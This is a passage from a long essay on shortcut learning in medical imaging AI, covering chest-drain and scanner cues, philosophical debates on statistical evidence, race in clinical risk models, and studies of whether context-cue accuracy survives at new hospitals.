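Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a model's AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Such a gap alone doesn't prove that a model used the drain, since treated patients might differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has more direct evidence. Its models consistently predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients who did not have the condition, although only one of its two data sets had drain records for those patients.

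Kina and Petersen isolated the effect by choosing which patients to test. They trained a network on data in which three quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others did not. They then tested it separately on patients who fitted this pattern and on exceptions. Its AUC was 0.995 on the first group and 0.23 on the second, which is much worse than guessing. Unlike in CoinRun, where the training data fitted both aims equally well, a quarter of the training cases here contradicted the cue.

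They then applied their correction, adjusting the predictions separately for patients with and without drains to a common base rate. The AUC became 0.73 on both test sets. The correction changed only the network's outputs, so the network must already have been extracting useful information about the lungs. This fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the intended task. A practical drawback is that someone has to know whether each new patient has a drain.

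Whether the fall from 0.995 to 0.73 is a loss depends on the task. A researcher searching an archive for every recorded pneumothorax has good reason to use the drains, but an emergency department looking for untreated patients does not. The emergency department's problem comes partly from the labels, which put treated and untreated cases in the same class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that developers should label and report such subgroups separately.

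Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax*, built a system to detect pneumothorax that had been missed. It also detects chest tubes, and it performed similarly with and without them. They showed that it could find real missed cases.

Timing can also rule out a cue. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink records a diagnostic judgement, possibly based on information missing from the photograph. If the hospital uses the model to help make that judgement, the ink won't be there yet. The portable scanner cue is available in time, since staff choose the machine before anyone reads the image.

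### Can designers say what they want in advance?

A critic can object that designers' intentions are vague and often invented after a model has failed, which would let people call any failure a misalignment and any success intended. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only once a test has exposed a failure. Developers may know which outputs they want, but they can't practically specify exactly how the model should produce them. Langosco and colleagues, for example, describe the agent's choice of the yellow gem as goal misgeneralisation *if* the designers meant it to collect lines, but nothing in the training settles whether they did.

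Defenders of the view can reply that designers should write down the intended use before they test the model. Medicine already has reporting rules about intended use. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, has a general checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under it, researchers should describe a test's intended use and clinical role. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) published a version for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should also explain how the test fits into an existing or new workflow, if that applies. This detail matters for chest drains because it can reveal whether the model sees the image before or after treatment.

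Regulators have moved more slowly. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft is not binding, though it includes an example of a model card, a standard summary that a developer can publish about a model. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre said in 2026 that the agency still planned to issue a final version. An FDA list of planned guidance puts it on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

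MedTech Dive also reports that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended-use population. This requirement addresses whether the 40% and 10% rates are right for the patients a hospital will use the model on, but not whether the model should output a probability, the strength of the evidence or the presence of an opacity. A phrase like "helps doctors detect pneumonia on chest X-rays" is compatible with all three. A useful statement would have to specify what the output means, which patients it covers and what its reader already knows.

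Developers could then test the model against the statement. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating required behaviour as a contract and using *stress tests* to detect when a model breaks it. One kind of test compares performance across subgroups, such as pneumothorax patients with and without drains. Another changes one feature of an image and checks the output. If a developer altered only the marks that identify the scanner, a model that estimates the strength of the evidence should give the same output, while one that estimates the probability of pneumonia may give a different output.

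Few developers seem to do this. In their 2024 review *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

A developer could also write a statement so broad that no cue would violate it. A tool for "estimating the probability of pneumothorax" may rely on drains and still do what the statement says, even if it misses most untreated patients. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that would make this harder, in which a model's future users help its developers define its stress tests.

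## The view that a group's rate is not evidence about one patient

Some philosophers object to applying the hospital's rates to individual patients, even if the rates are correct and the hospital wants a probability. Ten percent of the fixed-scanner patients have pneumonia, but that is a fact about 1,000 people, and these philosophers think it is the wrong kind of reason for a conclusion about one of them.

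### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

The objection comes mostly from the law of evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. John attended, and nobody knows anything else about him. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, yet most people think a court should not convict him on that figure. They would accept a videotape of him climbing the fence, even if such tapes were also wrong 1% of the time.

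In another standard case, a bus causes harm in an area where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. Courts typically won't find the company liable on market share alone, but they will if an eyewitness identifies the bus as the company's, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask what the witness adds, given that the risk of a mistake is the same.

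An earlier answer is that the witness's evidence is causally connected to the accident. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) discusses a similar case in which 60% of the taxis in town are red. If a witness says the taxi in the crash looked red, the fact that it was red would explain why it looked that way. The share of red taxis in town has no such connection to the crash.

A high probability doesn't make up for this. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. If the first man did it and a jury convicts him of murder because of the 95% figure, the jury is right only by luck. Thomson thinks people who demand individualised evidence want something that guarantees the verdict, and she sympathises with them.

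She accepts some statistical evidence. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, she counts this as individualised evidence for a rejected applicant who alleges discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

By Thomson's standard, an opacity is evidence about the patient because pneumonia would explain it. The use of a portable scanner is harder to classify. If pneumonia made the patient too weak to walk, it explains the portable scan as well. Thomson also accepts evidence that shares a cause with the fact it supports, so the scan would also count if frailty both kept the patient in bed and made infection more likely. The portable scan resembles the share of red taxis only if the patient is in bed for an unrelated reason, and a model given only the image can't identify those patients.

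### Would the belief have been different?

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they think underlies Thomson's account. They use a test called *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

They illustrate it with a lottery. If your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, then before you see the results you don't know that it lost, because you would believe the same thing if it had won. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a mistake is still one in a million, because the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if your ticket had won. Similarly, if another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses.

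Suppose a patient with pneumonia has an opacity on a portable scan. Without pneumonia, such a patient usually wouldn't have had the opacity, but might well have been scanned on the same machine. How often depends on why patients with pneumonia get portable scans. At the imaginary hospital, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without it are scanned on the portable machine. If pneumonia causes that whole difference and never moves anyone to the fixed machine, half of the pneumonia patients on the portable machine would have been there anyway. If frailty or some other condition causes the whole difference, all of them would have been. The scanner fails the test in both cases, though only just in the first. If pneumonia likewise causes the whole difference in opacity rates and never prevents an opacity, one in eight pneumonia patients with an opacity would have had one anyway, so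 the opacity passes.

These fractions, a half and an eighth, are the reciprocals of the likelihood ratios, 2 and 8. So if pneumonia causes the whole difference, sensitivity measures only how strong a cue is. It identifies a different kind of evidence only if the link between scanner and pneumonia has some other source.

A model's verdict can also be sensitive when one of its cues is not. With a 50% cut-off, the verdict of the model that uses the scanner still depends on the opacity on the portable machine, so its positive verdicts there pass the test. On the fixed machine its verdict is always negative, so a well patient would have received the same verdict if ill. These negative verdicts fail the test completely, although 90% of them are correct. With a cut-off between 13% and 47%, the verdict depends on the opacity on both machines and the problem disappears. At 10%, the model flags everyone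 on the portable machine, and the problem returns there. The objection is therefore most serious when the base rate alone determines the verdict.

Philosophers still dispute the test. Michael Pardo argues that the law should use *safety*, which is roughly whether a belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

### Accurate generalisations that mislead

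The philosopher Jessie Munton argued in 2019 that an accurate generalisation can have another flaw. People who hold a statistical belief also make an unstated assumption about where it applies. If that assumption is wrong, they will draw bad conclusions about cases they haven't seen, even though the statistic is correct.

"Forty per cent of patients with portable scans have pneumonia" is accurate at the first hospital. Someone might take it as a fact about portable scans, when it reflects how that hospital allocates its machines. This mistake is harmless at the first hospital but not at one that scans everybody at the bedside. Unlike the sensitivity test, Munton's argument doesn't count against using the rate for a patient in the population it describes. It explains why someone with a correct count can still be unprepared for a population shift.

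Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, goes further and argues that it can sometimes be rational to neglect demographic base rates. Her reason is that matching your beliefs to the evidence helps you know how things are, but may make it harder to learn how they could be.

### Outcomes and verdicts

Defenders of base rates reply that hospitals differ from courts. Much of their argument comes from Enoch and colleagues, who think that even courts should not sacrifice accuracy for knowledge. They ask whether you would rather your children live under a legal system that convicts only when the court knows the accused is guilty or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first system "epistemological fetishism".

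Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence in court is about incentives. If a court will convict John because 98% of the crowd didn't pay, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. This reason doesn't apply in the hospital, because patients don't choose whether to have pneumonia based on what a model will predict.

Enoch and colleagues also discuss Amit Pundik's observation that people readily rely on statistics in medical diagnosis. They answer that people may be willing to *act* on statistics but won't say that the statistics give them knowledge. In saying this, they concede most of what a hospital needs, because it has to decide whom to treat.

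Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, explain when the difference between medical and court predictions matters. They call a prediction *polar* if the person it concerns always prefers one end of the scale, as a defendant always wants a low score for the risk of reoffending. A patient deciding with a doctor whether to take antibiotics usually wants an accurate number, so that prediction is non-polar. But medical predictions can also be polar. If the hospital used the pneumonia model to allocate scarce intensive-care beds, patients would compete for high scores, and those on the fixed scanner could reasonably complain about starting at 10%.

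Another reply is that all medical evidence comes from groups. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors can't measure a patient's risk the way they measure blood pressure. They can only estimate it from other patients who seem similar, and different definitions of "similar" often give very different answers. The opacity's likelihood ratio of 8 was itself calculated from other people's X-rays.

Thomson anticipated this reply. She accepts that our confidence in a causal connection may rest entirely on statistics, including how often a witness mistakes other colours for red. In her view, we use such statistics to judge how sure we can be that the connection exists, but the verdict still depends on the connection. Her answer preserves the distinction between evidence that has a causal connection and evidence that lacks one, but it doesn't show that a doctor should ignore the second kind.

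### Race in clinical risk models

The most contentious group rates in medicine are those based on race. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2022), Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani argue that leaving race out of predictions harms patients of every race. Their reasoning is similar to Good's proof that free evidence never lowers a choice's expected utility. It requires only that race correlate with something relevant that the model doesn't already measure, whether or not race is biological or causes the illness.

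Manski and colleagues' opponents mostly accept the mathematics. By their account, the economist Briggs finds the central claim hard to refute but objects that race stands in for many other factors, often social ones. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, write that algorithms using race as a proxy for biology have led to inappropriate and unjust treatment. They want doctors to consider social conditions and structural racism instead. A critic named Jones, quoted in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, says that doctors' use of race encourages people to think that race is real. Manski and colleagues' calculation doesn't include that harm, because it counts only patients' expected health.

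The calculation also assumes the rates are right, but medical records can distort them. Paulus and Kent note that doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder for them there. A model trained on diagnoses could then direct screening towards people who already get plenty of it.

Removing race from estimates of kidney function can help and harm the same patients. One widely used equation for estimating kidney function included race. Critics worried that it gave Black patients higher estimates, which could make them less likely to receive treatment or join a transplant list. A US task force recommended an equation without race. But Manski and colleagues cite evidence that including race had made Black patients more likely to get metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function seems too low. They also cite a comparison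 in which many race-free equations misclassified more patients than equations with race did. The exception used a different blood marker, cystatin. This supports their view that doctors should use race only until they can measure what it stands for.

Soroush Saghafian, who studied risk models for breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, told Harvard Kennedy School that including race improves prediction but that the benefit to patients "is not as large as people think".

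Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined a calculator that estimates whether a feverish young child has a urinary infection. The calculator recommends taking urine through a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. In 2022, its developers removed race and added two predictors, the length of the fever and any history of infection. Detection rates for Black and other children became more equal. Twenty-seven Black children gained a catheter recommendation and seven lost one, while eight other children gained one and 35 lost one. But expected outcomes, on a scale based mainly on costs, hardly changed, at 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after. The difference in outcomes between the groups did not change significantly. Because the developers also added predictors, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race.

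Paulus and Kent explain that if a disease is more common in one group, and an imperfect test has the same error rates in both groups, a positive result will imply a different chance of disease in each. The model that ignores the scanner has equal error rates on the two machines, but a patient it flags has an 84% chance of pneumonia if scanned on one machine and 47% if scanned on the other.

### When a device stands in for a group

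Patients with portable scans are not a social group, so much of the moral objection to group rates seems not to apply to them. The objection does apply if the type of scanner reveals that a patient belongs to a social group.

Image models can detect a patient's race from chest X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, models reading the X-rays predicted race with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes, while body-mass index alone had an AUC of only 0.55. Some of the signal comes from how staff take the X-ray. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links technical settings to the race a model predicts, and reports that mitigating their influence reduced bias in underdiagnosis, which means wrongly calling an ill patient healthy. A model may therefore still pick up information about race from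 the X-ray machine's settings when its developer leaves race out of the inputs.

Device cues can also carry information beyond a patient's demographic group. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and found that those taken from front to back had more than three times the odds of showing consolidation, a dense patch in the lung. The link remained after adjustment for age and sex.

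A model that can detect a trait doesn't necessarily use it, a problem that also arose with the pretrained X-ray model that Glocker and colleagues examined. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They give a network two tasks, predicting a disease and predicting a trait such as age, with a shared set of internal features. By changing the size and direction of the training signal from the second task, they make the features carry more or less information about the trait. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings, and measured how well each model's features predicted age and how much its true and false positive rates varied with age. If models that encode more about age are systematically less fair, they conclude that age is acting as a shortcut.

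For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how well a model encoded age and how unfair it was was weak in the original data, at 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when patients were selected so that those with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without, and it disappeared when the ages were balanced. Even among models that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the biased data.

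The test gave different results for two other conditions. In models that detected an enlarged heart, encoding race correlated with unfairness, and some of the fairer models were just as accurate as the original. In a skin model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest and performance varied strongly with age, yet Brown and colleagues found no significant sign of a shortcut. But the correlation was 0.18, not much smaller than the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the lung data, so the acne result is only weak evidence that the model didn't use age as a shortcut.

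Developers could run the same test with scanner type as the trait. At the imaginary hospital, with a 50% cut-off, it would show a large effect on fairness, because the model that uses the scanner misses every case on the fixed machine. Brown and colleagues call an effect a shortcut only if it reduces fairness without "considerably" improving performance. Using the scanner raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.90, and they leave users to decide whether an improvement of that size is considerable.

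## Whether the accuracy gained from context cues survives at a new site

The five views differ partly on a factual question, whether the accuracy gained from context cues holds at a new hospital. People who would use every cue expect it to hold, and people who would leave out unstable cues expect it to disappear. Researchers can check by training a model at some hospitals and testing it at another.

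### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They trained one network on Mount Sinai's images, one on the NIH's and one on both, and kept Indiana as an outside test for all three. The AUCs were:

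| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals helped much less than the 0.931 suggests. The resulting network was hardly better at ranking Mount Sinai's patients than the one trained on Mount Sinai alone, and slightly worse than the NIH network at ranking the NIH's. A rule that ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

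The AUC can rise like this because it measures how often a model ranks the ill patient higher in a pair of one ill and one well patient. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the ill patients in the pooled test, and the NIH supplied about four in five of the well ones. So nearly three-quarters of the pairs have an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a well one from the NIH, and a model can rank all of these correctly by hospital alone. In most of the other pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so only reading the X-ray can help.

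The improvement had little practical value even at the hospitals that supplied the training data, because no doctor has to decide which of two patients in different cities is more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also set a cut-off for each test that would catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. On the pooled test, the network trained on both hospitals flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia. On the NIH's patients alone, it flagged 77% of those without pneumonia, the same share as at Indiana.

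The network scored 0.931 on X-rays from its own two hospitals combined and 0.815 at a new hospital in Indiana. The Indiana score is higher than the network's score within either of its own hospitals, and it is the highest of the three networks' scores there. The network seems to have classified the new hospital's X-rays about as well as the old ones, and to have lost only the benefit of telling hospitals apart.

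Indiana had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so these comparisons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and overlaps the intervals for the other two networks. The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at each other's hospitals but not at Indiana, where the test could have missed a moderate drop.

### Changing only the disease rates

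The three hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana (95% interval) |
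|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about as well at Indiana as at home. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did at home, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana.

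The networks trained on unequal rates also scored lower at Indiana than the network trained on equal ones. Carrying over the wrong base rate can't explain this by itself. At the second imaginary hospital, where everyone has a fixed scan, the model that uses the scanner multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so its AUC is 0.85, the same as for the model that ignores the scanner. The AUC falls below that only if a network is worse at detecting pneumonia from the lungs or treats some of the new hospital's images as if they came from the hospital with more pneumonia, and either could have happened at Indiana.

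The evidence for this extra harm is weaker than the evidence that the gain disappears. All five networks were tested on the same 39 Indiana cases, and the intervals overlap. In the most unequal groups, 990 of the 1,000 ill patients came from one hospital, so those networks also saw a narrower range of pneumonia.

However, a model can make serious errors even when its AUC holds steady. At the second imaginary hospital, the model that uses the scanner makes twice as many errors as the other model. Zech and colleagues found a similar problem with calibration. The slope relating predicted to observed risk should be 1, but it was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Re-estimating the base rate could correct some of this, but it would not restore the AUC of 0.931, because a model used at a single hospital can't rank that hospital's patients against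 another's.

### What the hospital cue predicted

Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% came from labelling. Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's images with software that read the radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels at the other two hospitals were stricter. Real differences between the patients probably mattered too, since most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients and all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The study can't separate the two causes.

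This is a problem for the argument that a model should use every cue. That argument needs the base rate of pneumonia at each hospital, but the network learned how often the *label* appeared. Recognising Mount Sinai partly helped it predict how the hospital's reports would be worded and how the software would read them. Even a careful count of the training labels would not reveal the mistake.

A network trained to recognise hospitals correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

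Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. A network distinguished inpatients from emergency patients without error on Mount Sinai's portable scans. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images afterwards. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients, so the device was a real cue to pneumonia within one hospital, though a much weaker one than in the imaginary hospital, where the rates were 40% and 10%.

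### Other X-ray collections

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, created the skew themselves by selecting training patients so that a trait matched the diagnosis every time. For example, every patient with heart failure might be of one sex and every patient without it of the other. They then tested the networks on patients among whom the trait and the diagnosis were unrelated. When the trait was sex, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, versus 0.81 for a network trained without the skew. For pneumonia, it was 0.53 instead of 0.78 in one public collection and 0.63 instead of 0.82 in another.

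A perfect match between sex and heart failure is an extreme case in which nothing in the training data distinguishes detecting one from detecting the other. The experiment therefore resembles the CoinRun game more than the imaginary hospital, where many patients don't fit the pattern. Jabbour and colleagues also found that one trait, the presence of a pacemaker, did no measurable harm, but few of their patients had one. They don't object to every correlation of this kind, and accept that a model may do better by learning that older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia.

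Much of the lost performance returned when a network was first trained to detect pneumonia in data without the skew, and only its last layer was then retrained on the skewed heart-failure data. With data skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems seemed accurate but relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers had gathered the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

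The shortcuts in a collection depend heavily on how people assemble it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for two shortcuts, differences in sharpness and in contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

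Britain's national collection shows that a cue can also be weaker than people expect. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* estimates that portable machines took 14.3% of X-rays for patients who tested positive and 16.7% for those who tested negative. The likelihood ratio is about 0.85, so a portable scan was very slight evidence against COVID-19, whereas the collection's organisers had expected portable scans to be more common among patients with the virus. The estimate is rough because staff seldom recorded that a machine was portable. Counting only scans marked as portable gives 1.4% and 0.9%, a ratio of about 1.6.

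The link is probably weak partly because the negative patients were ill too. Everyone in the collection had a COVID-19 test and a chest scan at about the same time, and many of those who tested negative probably had other lung conditions. A portable scan may be a sign that a patient is very ill without showing which illness they have. So the cue's value depends on which patients the COVID-19 patients are compared with, even if staff use the machines in the same way.

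The hospital itself would be a better cue for a model trained on this collection. One site in the East of England supplied 1,862 of the 4,332 patients who tested negative, and one in the Midlands supplied 1,511 of the 3,168 who tested positive. A model that recognised those two sites could do well on the collection without learning anything about the virus.

### Beer and knees

In December 2024, three researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, published a study in which networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which knees can't plausibly show. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. The network for beer had an AUC of 0.73, and the one for refried beans had an AUC of 0.63.

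The researchers attribute these results to shortcuts rather than chance. Differences between sites are one plausible source. In an earlier poster, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays in the same collection with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied considerably between centres. If people at one centre drink less beer, recognising the centre helps predict who avoids it. This would still help with new patients at the collection's five centres, but not with patients at a sixth.

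Some of the signal may not be specific to one site. Jabbour and colleagues could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. If knee X-rays also reveal sex, and beer drinking differs between men and women in much the same way everywhere, the accuracy gained from inferring sex would survive at a new site. An AUC of 0.73 doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from sex and how much from local cues.

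Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove the cues were only marginally successful because the networks used other patterns instead. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

Readers would probably doubt that a knee can reveal whether someone likes beer, but they might not question a similar result about arthritis. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, covers 33 studies. Of these, 97% trained their models on the dataset used in the beer study, and only 27% tested a model on outside data. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, but according to the review, whether someone has surgery also depends on things like access to care.

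### Tables in which every feature helped

The main evidence on the other side comes from data in tables. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several *domains*, such as different groups of people, so the researchers could train models in some and test them in others.

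For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also made a broader selection that added features whose influence is plausible but disputed. For diabetes, for example, they classed education as causal and obesity as arguably causal. They left high blood pressure out of both selections because they classed it as an effect of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy dropped no more than the causal models' did in a new domain, except in one task where the causal model mostly predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks with features that were effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn invariant relationships, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better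 than ordinary models trained on the broader selection of causal features.

To check whether misclassified features could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. The only exceptions to the result came from a task that predicts whether students answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the feature that records which skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although that feature is clearly a cause of the outcome.

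### The replies

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results don't contradict the theory behind causal prediction. In three of the data sets, they looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relation changed little or not at all for many non-causal features, and it changed the most for several features classed as causal. They conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured factors were affecting the outcome. They chose the three data sets where using all features had the largest advantage, so the pattern may be less clear in the other 13.

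Machlanski and colleagues also simulated the situation in which causal features should win. Their outcome is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r is a set of non-causal ones and s controls how r relates to the outcome. They trained models with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test, the model that used every feature did better. When s was −1, so that the relation had reversed, the model that used only x did better.

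If x and r are unrelated and there is plenty of training data, using r adds an average squared error proportional to (1 − s)², and ignoring it adds one proportional to s². These are equal at s = ½, so in this model a non-causal cue can lose up to half its strength at a new site and still be worth using. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in their simulations that causal features did best only after a strong shift.

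*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the results to *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the hidden factor varies between domains, even a causal feature may relate differently to the outcome. Non-causal features can then improve predictions by carrying information about the hidden factor.

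They analyse this using *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Their general formula simplifies to

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ),

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, φ the features the model has extracted and E the site. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the outcome within each site. The next is what the site alone reveals, and the third subtracts whatever part of that the features miss. The last is information lost between the features and the final prediction.

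The formula fits Zech and colleagues' result well. The hospital could be identified almost perfectly from the X-rays, so the third term was close to zero and the network's score on the pooled test benefited from everything the hospital indicated about the diagnosis. Indiana alone is a single site, so the second and third terms are both zero there, and what remains depends on how well the network reads the images.

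Reddy and colleagues argue that the terms for the site cancel out if there is hidden confounding and causation between features and outcome runs in only one direction. They conclude that models should learn how features and outcome are related at each site, not just what all sites have in common. The pneumonia data seem to contradict this cancellation, since the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. But their practical advice doesn't depend on the cancellation, and it supports keeping the cue and re-estimating its base rate.

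They tested their theory on real tables with a *sign consistency metric*, which counts how often each term changed in the helpful direction when moving from the causal features to the larger selections improved accuracy. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the term for information within sites did so 89% of the time. This supports the theory only weakly, because adding features usually adds information anyway. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) add in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that methods of this kind handle hidden confounding better than methods designed for new domains.

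The same experiments qualify the claim that more features are always better. These are the average accuracies in new domains:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

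Group DRO is designed to improve accuracy in the worst-performing group, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. For three of the five methods, models using only the arguably causal features did slightly better than models using all the features. This is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's result, because theirs concerns the best model for each task.

### Do tables and images conflict?

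Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 compares one network's performance where it was trained with its performance at a new site. A developer deciding whether to use a cue needs to compare models with and without it at the new site, as Nastl and Hardt do. Among the X-ray studies, the artificial groups and the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues come closest to this, and in both, the networks trained without the cue did better.

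Nastl and Hardt also tested a different rule from the one people usually propose for images: using only causes of what the model predicts. Under that rule, a pneumonia model could use neither the scanner nor the opacity, because pneumonia causes the opacity. Their results are strong evidence against discarding everything that isn't a cause, but much weaker evidence for keeping a cue that is known to change between hospitals.

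The new sites may also differ in kind. Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all features may work because the domains in their tables contain much the same kinds of cases in different proportions. A rule that makes the best prediction for each kind would then be best everywhere. This condition fails in the imaginary hospitals, where a fixed-scanner patient with an opacity is probably well at the first but probably ill at the second. Age and education also mean roughly the same thing in each domain, whereas the marks of a particular hospital have no consistent meaning elsewhere.

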